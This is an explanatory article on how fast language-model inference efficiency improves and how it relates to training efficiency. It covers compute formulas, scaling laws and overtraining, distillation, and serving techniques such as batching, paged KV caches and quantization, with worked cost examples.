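# Inference efficiency in language models: how fast it improves, and how it relates to training efficiency

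## What inference efficiency is and how it differs from training efficiency

A language model is a program that predicts text. A developer trains it once, which can occupy thousands of chips for months, and then runs it many times to answer questions, write code or do other work. Running the trained model is called inference. Inference efficiency is how little computation ("compute") a model of a given capability needs to perform a given task. Training efficiency is how little compute a developer needs to train a model to that capability.

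Inference and training efficiency have both improved quickly. Published estimates of how fast inference efficiency improves range from under 2x to several hundred times a year, largely because some studies track the price of a token, others the cost of completing a task, and others the energy the chips use. Comparing the estimates requires accounting for these differences. It is harder to determine whether the gains in inference efficiency are separate from the gains in training efficiency or partly the same.

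### Compute for training and for running

Language models read and write text in tokens, chunks that are often a short word or part of one. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a training dataset of 16.2 billion words, or 22.9 billion tokens, which is about 1.4 tokens per word. Providers usually quote prices per million tokens and charge more for the text the model writes than for the text a user sends.

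A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while the model runs. Large models have billions of them. To process one token, the model multiplies its parameters by the numbers that represent the text and adds up the results. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so a single pass through a model with N parameters (a "forward pass") requires about 2N operations per token.

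Training costs more per token, because the training program must also work out how to change each parameter so that the prediction improves. This "backward pass" computes two sets of derivatives, one for the parameters and one for the intermediate results that each layer hands to the next. Each set takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass, as *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, explains in an appendix. That adds 4N to the 2N of the forward pass and gives two rules of thumb:

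training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

inference compute ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens processed

In a dense model, every token passes through every parameter. Many current models instead use a mixture-of-experts design, which splits much of the network into "experts" and sends each token through only a few of them. The parameters a token passes through are called active. Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has about 1 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for any one token, according to *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI trends. At two operations per active parameter, each token takes about 64 billion operations, whereas a dense model of the same total size would need 2 trillion. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of the emissions from training AI models, also counts only active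 parameters when it estimates training compute for mixture-of-experts models.

The number of operations is only a rough guide to the cost of running such a model, because the chips must still hold all the experts in memory and often read most of them. According to Epoch AI, a mixture-of-experts model costs less to run than a dense model with the same total number of parameters, but more than a dense model with only as many parameters as the mixture-of-experts model has active.

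The rules also leave out attention, the step in which each token draws on the tokens before it, which takes more compute as the text gets longer. In Kaplan and colleagues' formula, attention increases the rest of the compute by a fraction equal to the context length divided by twelve times the model's width (how many numbers represent each token inside it). Their contexts were 1,024 tokens long, so they could ignore it. For a model 8,192 wide with the proportions they assumed, attention would take as much compute as everything else at about 98,000 tokens, a length that coding sessions now reach. The factor of 6 is still used, however. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for methods of analysing how models scale, keeps it and adds an explicit attention term.

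Suppose a developer trains a dense model with 10 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens. Training takes 6 × 10²² operations and an exchange of 1,000 tokens takes 2 × 10¹³, so the model could handle 3 billion such exchanges before inference used as much compute as training. This break-even point in tokens doesn't depend on the model's size. With N parameters and D training tokens, training takes 6ND operations and inference takes 2N per token, so the totals are equal once the model has processed 3D tokens, or three times as many as it was trained on. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, distinguish the compute for one inference, which is a technical property of the model, from the total over its lifetime, which depends on how much people use it. Inference efficiency concerns the compute for a task, so a developer's total inference compute can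 easily grow while efficiency improves.

### From compute to cost, and from cost to price

What a task costs the provider is a product of quantities that change for different reasons:

cost per task = tokens per task × compute per token × cost per unit of useful compute

price per task = cost per task × markup

Tokens per task and compute per token are mainly algorithmic. The number of tokens a model writes before it reaches an answer depends on how its developer trained it, and often on an effort setting that the user chooses. Compute per token depends on the number of active parameters and the design of the attention step. Multiplying the two gives the number of operations a task needs. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic progress in inference as the fall in this number over time. This broad definition includes better training data, mixture-of-experts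 designs, and distillation, which is the training of a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one.

The cost per unit of useful compute depends on both hardware and software. A chip's rated speed is a maximum, and useful compute is the share of it that goes into the arithmetic the model needs. If a chip spends half its time waiting for data from memory, each useful operation costs twice as much as it would at the rated speed. Cheaper or faster chips lower this cost, as does serving software that keeps the chips busy, for instance by handling many users' requests in one batch. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* pages therefore treat inference capacity and raw computing capacity as separate series.

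Serving software is hard to classify. It can make a task cheaper without changing the number of operations, so it falls outside a strict reading of Gundlach and colleagues' definition. But if a researcher starts from the fall in prices and divides out the improvement in chips' rated speed per dollar, the remainder will include the serving gains, and the researcher will probably label it "algorithmic".

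The markup is a commercial factor. A provider with a 50% gross margin charges twice its cost. In a note on Kimi K2.6, Epoch AI compares the model's price of $4 per million output tokens with that of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which is 7.5 times higher. It guesses that OpenAI earns a 50% gross margin while Moonshot sells close to cost. If both guesses are right, the gap in cost is only 3.75x, and OpenAI's margin accounts for the rest. Competition can also lower prices over time without any technical change. If the markup shrinks from 4x cost to 1x over two years, prices fall by an extra 2x a year. The effect then stops, since few firms sell below cost indefinitely.

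Price per token doesn't account for how many tokens a task takes. In a hypothetical example, a model with 50 billion active parameters uses 2,000 tokens on a task. Useful compute costs $3 per 10¹⁸ operations and the provider charges twice its compute cost, so the price is $0.60 per million tokens and the task costs the user 0.12 cents. The model's successor has half the active parameters, but it is a reasoning model, trained to write a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, and it uses 20,000 tokens on the same task. The price per token halves, but the price of the task rises fivefold to 0.6 cents because the successor uses ten times as many tokens.

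The cost per token also depends on speed, even for one model on one set of chips. Erdil's *Inference economics of language models* (2025) shows that delivering tokens faster to each user raises the cost of each token. Two providers may therefore charge different prices for the same model only because they serve it at different speeds.

### Gains that help training, running or both

A better optimiser, the rule by which training adjusts the parameters, can improve training efficiency without changing inference efficiency. If it lets a developer reach the same capability in a model of the same size with half as many training tokens, training compute halves. The finished model has as many parameters as before, so it still takes 2N operations to process each token.

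Speculative decoding improves only inference efficiency and doesn't change the cost of the large model's original training run. A small "draft" model guesses the next several tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in a single forward pass and keeps those that match its own predictions. Each accepted guess saves the large model a pass. Epoch AI explains that this raises output only when memory access limits the chips' speed, because checking the guesses uses arithmetic capacity that would otherwise sit idle. The method therefore lowers the cost of useful compute.

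A design that reaches the same capability with half the active parameters, on the same training data, improves both training and inference efficiency. The parameter count appears in both rules of thumb, so training compute and inference compute per token each fall by half. A researcher who estimated the two gains separately and multiplied them would get 4x. Whether that is the right answer depends on the question, but neither training nor running the model has become four times as efficient.

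Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* describes how a developer can make each token cheaper to generate by training a smaller model on more data. This requires more training compute, so it is a tradeoff rather than an efficiency gain. The line between training and inference has also blurred since developers began to rely on reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the scores. Generating these attempts is inference, so a method that makes models cheaper to run can also make this part of training cheaper.

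### Fixed-capability cost and frontier cost

Fixed-capability cost is the lowest cost, at a given date, of reaching a set level of performance, such as a certain score on a benchmark (a standard test). Frontier cost is the cost of running the best-performing model at that date. Fixed-capability cost can fall steeply while frontier cost rises.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives reasons for the fall in cost that correspond to the terms of the cost identity. Smaller models come to match older and larger ones, partly through distillation, which lowers the compute per token. Developers train models to reason more concisely, so a task takes fewer tokens. Chips deliver more operations per dollar. The essay gives the hypothetical example of a job that costs $50,000 with the first model able to do it. If costs fell by 10x a year, the same job would cost $5,000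 after one year and $500 after two.

At the frontier, performance keeps rising, partly because developers use more compute for each answer. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) describes a shift from scaling up compute for pre-training (the initial training on large amounts of text) to scaling up compute for running models. Harder tasks also tend to need more steps. Gundlach and colleagues use a made-up example to show how the price of inference can fall while the cost of running the best model rises. If the price falls by 10x but the next improvement in score needs 100x more inference, running the best model costs 10x more.

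A study's choice of models determines which of the two it measures. A study that includes only models that were the best available at release measures frontier cost, however many years it covers, because it leaves out the cheaper models that later matched them. A developer can spread the cost of training over all its users, but every task adds to the cost of inference. A rising frontier cost therefore falls directly on people who want the newest capability, though they can wait for it to get cheaper if the task allows.

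### Converting between rates

Studies report rates in different units. The common one here is the factor per year, where 3x a year means cost falls to a third in twelve months. Economists often use percentages per quarter or log points, which are changes in the natural logarithm of the price. If the price falls by a factor of F per year, it falls by ln F log points per year and halves every 12 × ln 2 / ln F months. If it falls by a fraction q per quarter, then F = 1/(1 − q)⁴.

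| Factor per year | Fall per year | Fall per quarter | Log points per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7x | 40% | 12% | 0.51 | 16 months |
| 3x | 67% | 24% | 1.10 | 7.6 months |
| 10x | 90% | 44% | 2.30 | 3.6 months |
| 13x | 92% | 47% | 2.54 | 3.3 months |
| 100x | 99% | 68% | 4.61 | 1.8 months |

Large differences in the rate of improvement look small when written as annual percentage reductions, since 10x and 100x a year become 90% and 99%. Log points can be mistaken for percentages, but a fall of 0.51 log points is a fall of 40%, not 51%. Efficiency gains and cost reductions are also easy to confuse. A 30% annual increase in performance per dollar is a factor of 1.3x, while a 30% annual drop in the cost of fixed performance is a factor of 1/0.7, or about 1.43x.

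Some sources use orders of magnitude (OOM), which are powers of ten. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard lets readers switch between units, so growth of 5x a year also appears as a doubling every 5.2 months or 0.7 OOM a year. Changes measured over different periods also need converting to a common one. A fall to a quarter of the starting cost over eighteen months is about 2.5x a year, though it is little evidence of what will happen in the next eighteen. Factors multiply across the terms of the cost identity, while log points add. A 3x gain from algorithms and a 1.4x gain from chips therefore make 4.2x together, provided that neither estimate already includes part of the other gain.

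### Why forecasters care

Training efficiency affects how capable a model a developer can build with its chips, while inference efficiency affects how many copies of that model the chips can then run. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about automated AI research, estimates how many copies a leading company could deploy as AI researchers and how fast they would think. For a crude estimate from the rules of thumb, suppose a developer trains on D tokens over T seconds and each copy then processes r tokens a second. The training chips can run about 3D/(Tr) copies at once. With ten trillion training tokens, 100 days of training and 10 tokens a second per copy, that is roughly 350,000 copies. This generously assumes that the chips stay as busy in inference as they were in training. If better algorithms then halve the compute per token, the same chips can run twice as many copies.

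## Theory: how training choices set the cost of running a model

A model's size largely determines how much compute it takes to run, and its developer chooses that size before training starts. Scaling laws, formulas that researchers fit to the results of many training runs, describe how this choice affects the finished model. Researchers can also use them to calculate how much less compute a model needs to run when training improves.

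### The compute-optimal model

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next, so better predictions mean a lower loss. Researchers often use loss as a stand-in for capability. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and fitted this formula to their final losses:

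L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text.

Training compute is about 6ND, so a developer with a fixed budget C can only enlarge the model by training it on fewer tokens. Substituting D = C/(6N) into the formula and setting the derivative to zero gives the best size, at which

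αA/N^α = βB/D^β

The optimal size grows in proportion to C^a, where C is training compute and a = β/(α + β). If α and β are equal, a is one half, so the optimal size and the optimal number of tokens both grow with the square root of training compute. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated a in three ways and got 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. For a tenfold larger compute budget, Kaplan and colleagues had earlier recommended 5.5 times as many parameters but only 1.8 times as many tokens.

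To test their result, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla used the same training compute as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters, and outperformed it on a wide range of tests. It also needs only a quarter as many operations per token, a saving that came from a better training recipe and required no change to the serving software.

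The estimate of 0.46 came from a faulty direct fit of the formula. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 data points from a figure in the original paper and fitted the formula again. They found that the published constants implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla was trained on only 20. The original optimiser had stopped too early, and the original paper had rounded the constants. The new fit gives E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. With these values, a ≈ 0.51 (standard error 0.02), and the best ratio returns to about 20 tokens per parameter. An exponent of one half is well within the margin of error.

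Later work mostly supports the exponent but leaves more doubt about the formula. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) varied the original analysis in several ways and confirmed its guidance. But *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of over 50 scaling-law papers, found that differences in training setup and curve fitting can lead to significantly different conclusions. *Skaling* (2026) found that a formula in which the effects of size and data interact predicted unseen runs better than the original formula in most tests. The difference matters most for models far from the usual ratio of tokens to parameters, where the original has to extrapolate.

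### The square-root rule

Suppose better algorithms make each parameter as useful as g parameters were before, and each training token as useful as h tokens were. The loss becomes

L = E + A/(gN)^α + B/(hD)^β

The improvement divides the training compute of every option by the same factor, so the model that reaches a given loss with the least compute has the same effective quantities, gN and hD, as before. It now has 1/g as many parameters and trains on 1/h as many tokens, which reduces training compute by a factor of r = gh. If the improvement is neutral, meaning that it helps parameters and data equally, then g and h both equal √r. The model then has 1/√r as many parameters, and since a forward pass takes about 2N operations per token, the compute needed to run it on each token also falls by a factor of √r.

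For example, if the training compute needed to match Chinchilla's ability fell to a quarter, a developer could do it with 35 billion parameters and 0.7 trillion tokens. Each token would take 70 billion operations instead of 140 billion, so inference efficiency would double even if nobody had worked on serving. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) assumes that progress in training algorithms raises training efficiency 2.8x a year. By the same square-root rule, inference efficiency would rise about 1.7x a year.

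Across models with different training budgets, compute per token similarly scales with the square root of training compute. Training a model with N parameters on 20 tokens per parameter takes C = 6 × N × 20N = 120N² operations, so running it takes 2N ≈ 0.18√C operations per token. Villalobos and Atkinson found that the compute for a single inference in published language models is usually close to the square root of training compute, though with a lot of variation. Gundlach and colleagues use the same relation in *The Price of Progress* to choose how to model benchmark scores against price. The relation also implies that a user with enough compute to run a model ten times larger gets one that took about 100 times as much compute to train.

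### Where the rule breaks down

Improvements need not be neutral. If a new method only makes data more useful, the best model stays the same size and its running cost doesn't change. If the method only makes parameters more useful, the running cost falls by the full factor r. *Meek Models* cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues that parameter efficiency grows about ten times more slowly than data efficiency. At a ten-to-one ratio, a tenfold training gain would make tokens only about 1.2x cheaper, compared with 3.2x under the square-root rule. This estimate comes from fitted scaling laws, so the ratio is uncertain.

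The rule also assumes that developers minimise training compute alone. A developer who expects heavy use has a reason to choose a smaller model, and a neutral improvement strengthens that reason. The improvement divides training compute by r but running compute by only √r, so running the model takes up a larger share of total compute. The developer can then lower the total by shrinking the model further, so compute per token falls by more than a factor of √r overall.

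A third assumption is that the new model uses as many tokens per answer as the old one, which is false if the new model reasons at greater length.

Finally, parameter count doesn't fully determine running cost, because a developer can make a model faster by changing its shape without making it smaller. *Scaling Inference-Efficient Language Models* describes 63 training runs that varied the model's shape, size and data. Wide models with few layers did better in these experiments, and the resulting Morph-1B model has 1.8x better latency than comparable open models at the same accuracy.

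### Overtraining

A ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, it is optimal only in that sense. A developer who also pays to run the model has a different problem. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, hold the loss fixed and choose N and D to minimise

6ND + 2NT

where T is the number of tokens the model will process over its lifetime. When T is large, the best choice is a smaller model with more training data than the compute-optimal ratio. This is called overtraining.

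Chinchilla shows how the exchange works. With Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, its loss is 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.9739. Halving the number of parameters multiplies the size term by 2^0.3478, or about 1.27, which raises it to 0.1037. The data term must then fall to 0.0530 to keep the total the same, and that takes (0.0752/0.0530)^(1/0.3658), or 2.6 times, as many tokens. Half the parameters and 2.6 times the tokens make 1.3 times the training compute. The same calculation for smaller models gives:

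| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute | Compute per token when running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 1x | 1x |
| 35 billion | 3.6 trillion | 104 | 1.3x | 1/2 |
| 17.5 billion | 29 trillion | 1,680 | 5.2x | 1/4 |
| 14 billion | 137 trillion | 9,800 | 20x | 1/5 |

The first halving adds about 1.8 × 10²³ operations to training and saves 7 × 10¹⁰ on each token, so it reduces total computation after the model has processed 2.5 trillion tokens. Halving the model again reduces the total only if it will process more than about 66 trillion. For comparison, Epoch AI cites a statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company was generating about 100 billion tokens a day. At that rate, a model would process 2.5 trillion tokens in 25 days and 66 trillion in almost two years. A model with fewer than about 10.7 billion parameters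 can't match Chinchilla with any amount of training data, because its size term alone exceeds Chinchilla's size and data terms combined.

These results are sensitive to the constants. With Hoffmann and colleagues' own unrounded values, halving the model takes 0.92x the training compute and quartering it takes 1.19x. Halving reduces training compute because those constants imply that Chinchilla was too large for its compute budget.

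Sardana and colleagues use the published constants, so their estimated savings have the same uncertainty. For a developer who wants the quality of a compute-optimal 13-billion-parameter model and expects it to process 2 trillion tokens, they recommend a 7-billion-parameter model, which cuts total compute by 17%. If the developer instead wants the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model and expects demand of 10 trillion tokens, they recommend 13.6 billion parameters and 2.84 times the data, which cuts total compute by 28%. When demand is well below the number of training tokens, the compute-optimal model is close to the best choice.

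They also tested whether small models keep learning from so much data. They trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters, using up to 10,000 tokens per parameter for the smallest and at most 1,000 for the others. Loss kept falling throughout, and average scores on a broad set of tests rose as it fell. But when they fitted the formula only to runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter, it overestimated the benefit of extra data at higher ratios. Most of Hoffmann and colleagues' data came from that lower range. The 1.3x figure is therefore near the limit of what the evidence supports, and quartering the model probably takes more than 5.2x the data.

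Developers already train at these ratios. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on 15 trillion tokens, which is nearly 1,900 per parameter for the 8-billion-parameter version. But the supply of text is a limit. *Pre-training under infinite compute*, by Kim, Kotha and colleagues, points out that compute is growing much faster than the amount of web text available. For a few years, an industry that moves from compute-optimal to overtrained models can cut running costs faster than the square-root rule predicts, but the training compute required rises steeply as models approach the minimum size.

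### Exchange rates between training and inference

Overtraining is one of several ways to exchange one kind of compute for the other. Villalobos and Atkinson estimated how far each could go before the exchange became too expensive, which they defined as a marginal rate worse than 6 to 1. Converted from orders of magnitude, their largest ranges are:

| Technique | Range in training compute | Range in inference compute |
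|---|---|---|
| Changing the ratio of data to parameters | 16x | 5x |
| Pruning | about 10x | about 10x |
| Tree search in games | 40x | 40x |
| Repeated sampling, answers expensive to check | 10x | 28x |
| Repeated sampling, answers cheap to check | 1,000x | 1,000,000x |

According to the row for data and parameters, a developer can make a model about 5x cheaper to run by spending about 16x more on training. The 16x is close to the 20x that the refitted constants give for Chinchilla.

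Pruning also makes a model smaller. The version Villalobos and Atkinson studied trains a network, removes the 20% of its remaining weights closest to zero, resets the others to their starting values and trains again. Each round trains a smaller network, so repeating this until 10% of the weights remain takes about 4.5 times the original training compute. Their data came from image models, and they suspect that the large models pruned well partly because those models had overfitted.

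Tree search and repeated sampling can save training compute by using more at run time. In tree search, a game-playing program examines more possible moves before choosing one. Villalobos and Atkinson measured this tradeoff in the board game Hex and found that it disappeared as play approached perfection. Repeated sampling means generating many answers and keeping the best. It works well when a computer can check answers with little computation, for instance by running a program against tests. But the millionfold range comes from extending a fitted curve to twice the span of its data, and Villalobos and Atkinson have little confidence in it. Results on mathematics problems levelled off much sooner.

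Savings from different techniques can overlap. Overtraining and pruning both reduce the number of parameters, so a developer who has used one has less to gain from the other. Villalobos and Atkinson expect combined techniques to cut training or inference compute by a factor of 100 to 1,000 at most, unless answers are easy to check. For a single technique, their rule of thumb is that cutting one kind of compute by 10x requires increasing the other by somewhat more than 10x.

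A later comparison of reasoning models, in MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, gives a roughly similar result. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, one model needed 111,300 tokens to reach 70%, and a model with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million. That is 14 times as many tokens, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude, although MIRI gives 1.4. The difference in inference compute is probably smaller, since a model with less training compute usually has fewer parameters and so uses less compute per token.

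When training and inference compute can be exchanged at a rate near one to one, developers can reduce total compute by balancing the two. Suppose a developer spends 1 unit of compute on training and 100 on inference. Training with 10 units instead would cut inference to 10, reducing the total from 101 to 20 at the same performance. If multiplying training compute by 10^β saves a factor of 10^α in inference, total compute is lowest when β times the training compute equals α times the inference compute. Epoch AI concludes that developers should spend similar amounts on training and inference unless the exchange rate is very far from one to one. The argument holds only if developers can predict demand and still have ways to trade one kind of compute for the other.

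### Speed and cost per token

Erdil's *Inference economics of language models* uses a model of the hardware to explain why faster tokens cost more. To produce the next token, a chip reads the parameters from memory and then does the arithmetic for every request in the batch. Reading the parameters takes as long for one request as for a hundred, so larger batches reduce the reading time per request. This benefit ends when the arithmetic takes as long as the reading. For a model stored in 16-bit numbers on an Nvidia H100 chip, that happens at about 300 requests, based on the chip's rated speeds.

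A provider can deliver tokens faster by splitting the model across more chips, so that each chip reads a smaller share of it. But the chips must exchange results several times in every layer, and the delay from these exchanges grows with the number of chips until adding more makes the model slower. Taking both effects into account, Erdil finds that a dense model's top speed is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of its parameter count. Google's PaLM models fit this pattern, with best times of 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token at 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters.

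Smaller models are therefore both cheaper and faster. Under the square-root rule, a 16-fold gain in training efficiency makes a model four times smaller, which doubles its top speed according to Erdil's result. If the provider uses part of the gain to offer higher speed, the cost per token falls by less than fourfold. In Erdil's full model, which includes limits on network bandwidth, cost also rises roughly with size. In setups suited to customers who value speed highly, a million tokens costs $0.27 with Llama 3 70B and $1.31 with Llama 3.1 405B, which has 5.8 times as many parameters and runs at just over half the speed.

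Running cost depends less on model size when texts are long, because for each new token the model also rereads stored results from all the earlier ones, known as the KV cache. Mistral Large 2, a dense model with 123 billion parameters, reads 36 gigabytes of cache per token when the text is 100,000 tokens long. At $2 an hour for an H100, the time spent reading the cache alone costs about $6 per million tokens. DeepSeek-V3 uses a different attention design, and its cache is about a sixth as large. On long texts, cutting the parameter count by a factor of √r lowers the cost by a smaller factor unless the cache shrinks as well.

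### Distillation

Distillation trains a "student" model on the probabilities that a "teacher" model, usually a larger one, assigns to all the possible next tokens, whereas ordinary training uses only the token that came next in the text. One expensive training run for the teacher can help produce many small models that are cheap to run. When training efficiency improves, the same budget pays for a better teacher, and its students can improve without costing more to run.

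*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) measured when distillation saves compute, using teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, trained on up to 512 billion tokens. Distillation was more efficient than ordinary training only if the teacher already existed or had other uses, and only up to an amount of compute that grew with the size of the student. For a developer who needs one small model and has no teacher, training the small model directly is more efficient. If training the teacher takes T compute and distillation saves s on each student, the savings equal the compute used to train the teacher after T/s students.

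The teacher must also process the students' training text. A teacher with ten times as many parameters as the student uses 20 operations per student parameter on each token, while training the student takes 6. The developer can store the teacher's outputs and reuse them for several students. The teacher's processing is inference, so distillation, like reinforcement learning, gets cheaper when models become cheaper to run.

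Busbridge and colleagues found that improving the teacher can raise the student's loss, because a student has trouble imitating a teacher that is too far ahead of it. They also found that distillation can't beat ordinary training when both have enough data or compute. Distillation therefore reduces the compute needed to train a small model, but not the minimum size that can reach a given loss. Their experiments measured prediction of English web text, so they don't show how well distillation transfers narrower skills.

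### What theory can and can't establish

Theory links inference efficiency to training efficiency. If developers train compute-optimally and use the same number of tokens per answer, a threefold gain in training efficiency makes each token about 1.7x cheaper when the gain reduces the parameters and training data needed by the same factor. The saving ranges from none, if the gain only reduces the data needed, to 3x, if it only reduces the parameters.

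None of these formulas includes time, so the actual rates of improvement have to come from measurement. The formulas don't determine how fast training improves, how the gain divides between data and parameters, or how much developers already overtrain. They also don't cover gains from serving software and chips.

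## Engineering tests: what serving methods save on fixed hardware

Software that produces more tokens per second on the same hardware can lower a provider's cost of running a model without retraining it. Engineers can measure the saving directly by running one model on one type of chip with and without a method and comparing the speeds, so the cause of a gain is rarely in doubt.

### Prefill, decode and batching

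A server handles each request in two phases. In the first, prefill, it processes the prompt. The whole prompt is available from the start, so the chip can process all of its tokens at once and use each parameter many times after reading it from memory. Prefill speed therefore depends mainly on how fast the chip does arithmetic. In the second phase, decode, the model generates its answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. To generate one token for one user, a chip running a dense model must read every parameter from memory, and its arithmetic units are idle for most of that time, so decode speed depends mainly on memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip reads its memory.

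In both phases, the server adds each token's intermediate results ("keys" and "values") to the KV cache so the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for each new token.

Batching lets many requests share each read of the model's parameters, but they can't share caches in the same way because each has its own text.

Suppose a provider runs a dense model with 70 billion parameters on one H100. The parameters (or "weights") take up 70 gigabytes at 8 bits each. The chip reads 3.35 terabytes a second, so reading the weights for each pass takes 21 milliseconds, and a single user gets about 48 tokens a second. At $2 an hour for the chip, a million tokens cost $11.60. Each token takes 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations, and the chip is rated at about 2 × 10¹⁵ a second, so the arithmetic takes only about a three-hundredth of the reading time. A batch of 300 users would therefore get 14,000 tokens a second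 in total, at 4 cents per million. Prefill is already this efficient because it processes the prompt's tokens together. A prompt of 1,000 tokens takes about 70 milliseconds to process, while writing 1,000 tokens for one user takes 21 seconds.

But memory runs out long before the batch reaches 300. The weights take up 70 of an H100's 80 gigabytes, which leaves 10 for the cache. In a model with the dimensions of Llama 3 70B, each token adds about 0.33 megabytes to the cache, so 10 gigabytes are enough for 30 users with 1,000 tokens each. Together they get about 1,260 tokens a second, at 44 cents per million tokens. Eight chips that share one copy of the weights have 570 gigabytes left for the cache, enough for about 1,700 such users, or more than 200 per chip.

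These figures are upper limits because they assume that the chip always reads at its rated speed and that arithmetic and reading overlap perfectly. They also ignore prefill time on the same chip and delays when several chips exchange results. *LLMs or Naive Bayes?* (2026) applies the same formula to OLMo-2-1B, a model with 1.48 billion parameters, on an RTX 3090 graphics card. The limit is 316 passes a second, and the measured peak was 200, or 63% of the limit. The paper attributes the gap to attention and to the overhead of launching kernels, the small programs that a chip runs one after another. Increasing the batch size beyond eight didn't raise output, which the paper attributes to the time spent reading weights. That explanation is doubtful, since larger batches should help when reading weights is the bottleneck. Some other overhead probably limited output.

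The gap is much wider for a large model at high speed. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, a collection from a chip-industry research firm, puts the limit for the open model GLM-5 at 3,047 tokens a second for one user, on eight NVIDIA B200 chips with 4-bit weights. Conventional software reached at most 256 tokens a second on any tested system. Memory bandwidth has grown two- to threefold with each chip generation, but the delay before a read begins hasn't improved. Neither this delay nor the time to launch kernels shrinks when there is less work. TileRT, which compiles the whole decode step into a single kernel, reached 494 tokens a second with 8-bit weights. That is about a third of the limit for 8-bit weights, and TileRT can serve only one user at a time.

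Serving each user faster makes tokens much more expensive, because each chip produces fewer of them in total. In one configuration that SemiAnalysis tested, raising each user's speed from about 25 to 260 tokens a second cut each chip's total output from 5,900 to 200. Anthropic offers the same tradeoff in "fast mode" for Claude Opus 4.6, which *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) describes as roughly 2.5 times the speed for 6 to 12 times the price. A claim that a method makes tokens 3x cheaper is hard to interpret unless the comparison holds the speed per user constant.

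### Paged caches and continuous batching

Early serving systems reserved a continuous stretch of memory for each request, long enough for the longest answer it might produce. Most answers are shorter, so much of this memory stayed empty. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (2023) introduced a cache that grows in small blocks, which can sit anywhere in memory, much as operating systems manage memory. Requests that begin with the same text can share the blocks for that text. vLLM, the serving program built on this idea, had 2 to 4 times the throughput (total tokens per second) of the best systems of the time.

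The example above helps explain the size of the gain. If the server reserved space for 4,000 tokens per user but each user needed only 1,000, it could fit 7 users instead of 30, and total output would fall from 1,260 to about 320 tokens a second.

Continuous batching reduces the time that places in a batch sit empty. A simple server starts a batch of requests together and admits new ones only after the longest answer is finished. If the average answer is half as long as the longest, half the places are empty on average. With continuous batching, the server fills each place as soon as it becomes free, so it can produce up to twice as many tokens in the same time.

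Paging slows the attention kernels, because they must look up where each block is. Prabhu, Nayak and colleagues (2024) found in *vAttention* that paged kernels were up to 37% slower than unpaged ones in prefill with one widely used library and up to 42% slower with another. In decode, the first library's paged kernels were up to 12% slower. The larger batches that paging allows more than made up for this in vLLM's original tests, but a provider that mostly processes long prompts gains less.

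A server can also use prefix caching, which means keeping a cache after finishing an answer and reusing it when the next request begins with the same text. This matters most for coding agents, which send their whole history back to the model at every step. In AgentX, a test in which SemiAnalysis replays recorded coding-agent sessions, the median input is 140,000 tokens, and a server could reuse a median of 99.2% of the input from its cache. At those medians, a server that kept every cache would prefill only about 1,100 new tokens.

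### Quantization

Quantization stores a model's numbers in fewer bits, usually 8 or 4 instead of 16. Going from 8-bit to 4-bit weights shrinks the 70-billion-parameter model to 35 gigabytes and raises a single user's speed from 48 to 96 tokens a second. A full batch gains more because the 8-bit weights almost filled the chip's memory. Space for the cache grows from 10 gigabytes to 45, enough for 137 users, and their total output is about 5,700 tokens a second, 4.6 times as much as before. If memory had been plentiful, halving the number of bits would have at most doubled output.

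Tests on recent chips suggest that switching from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers less than doubles speed. Patel and colleagues compared NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 linked chips, with the older H100 on DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. Per chip, the rack was up to 65 times faster when both used 8-bit numbers and up to 100 times faster when the rack used 4-bit numbers. The ratio suggests that the switch made the rack about 1.5 times faster, though the two maximums may have been measured at different speeds per user.

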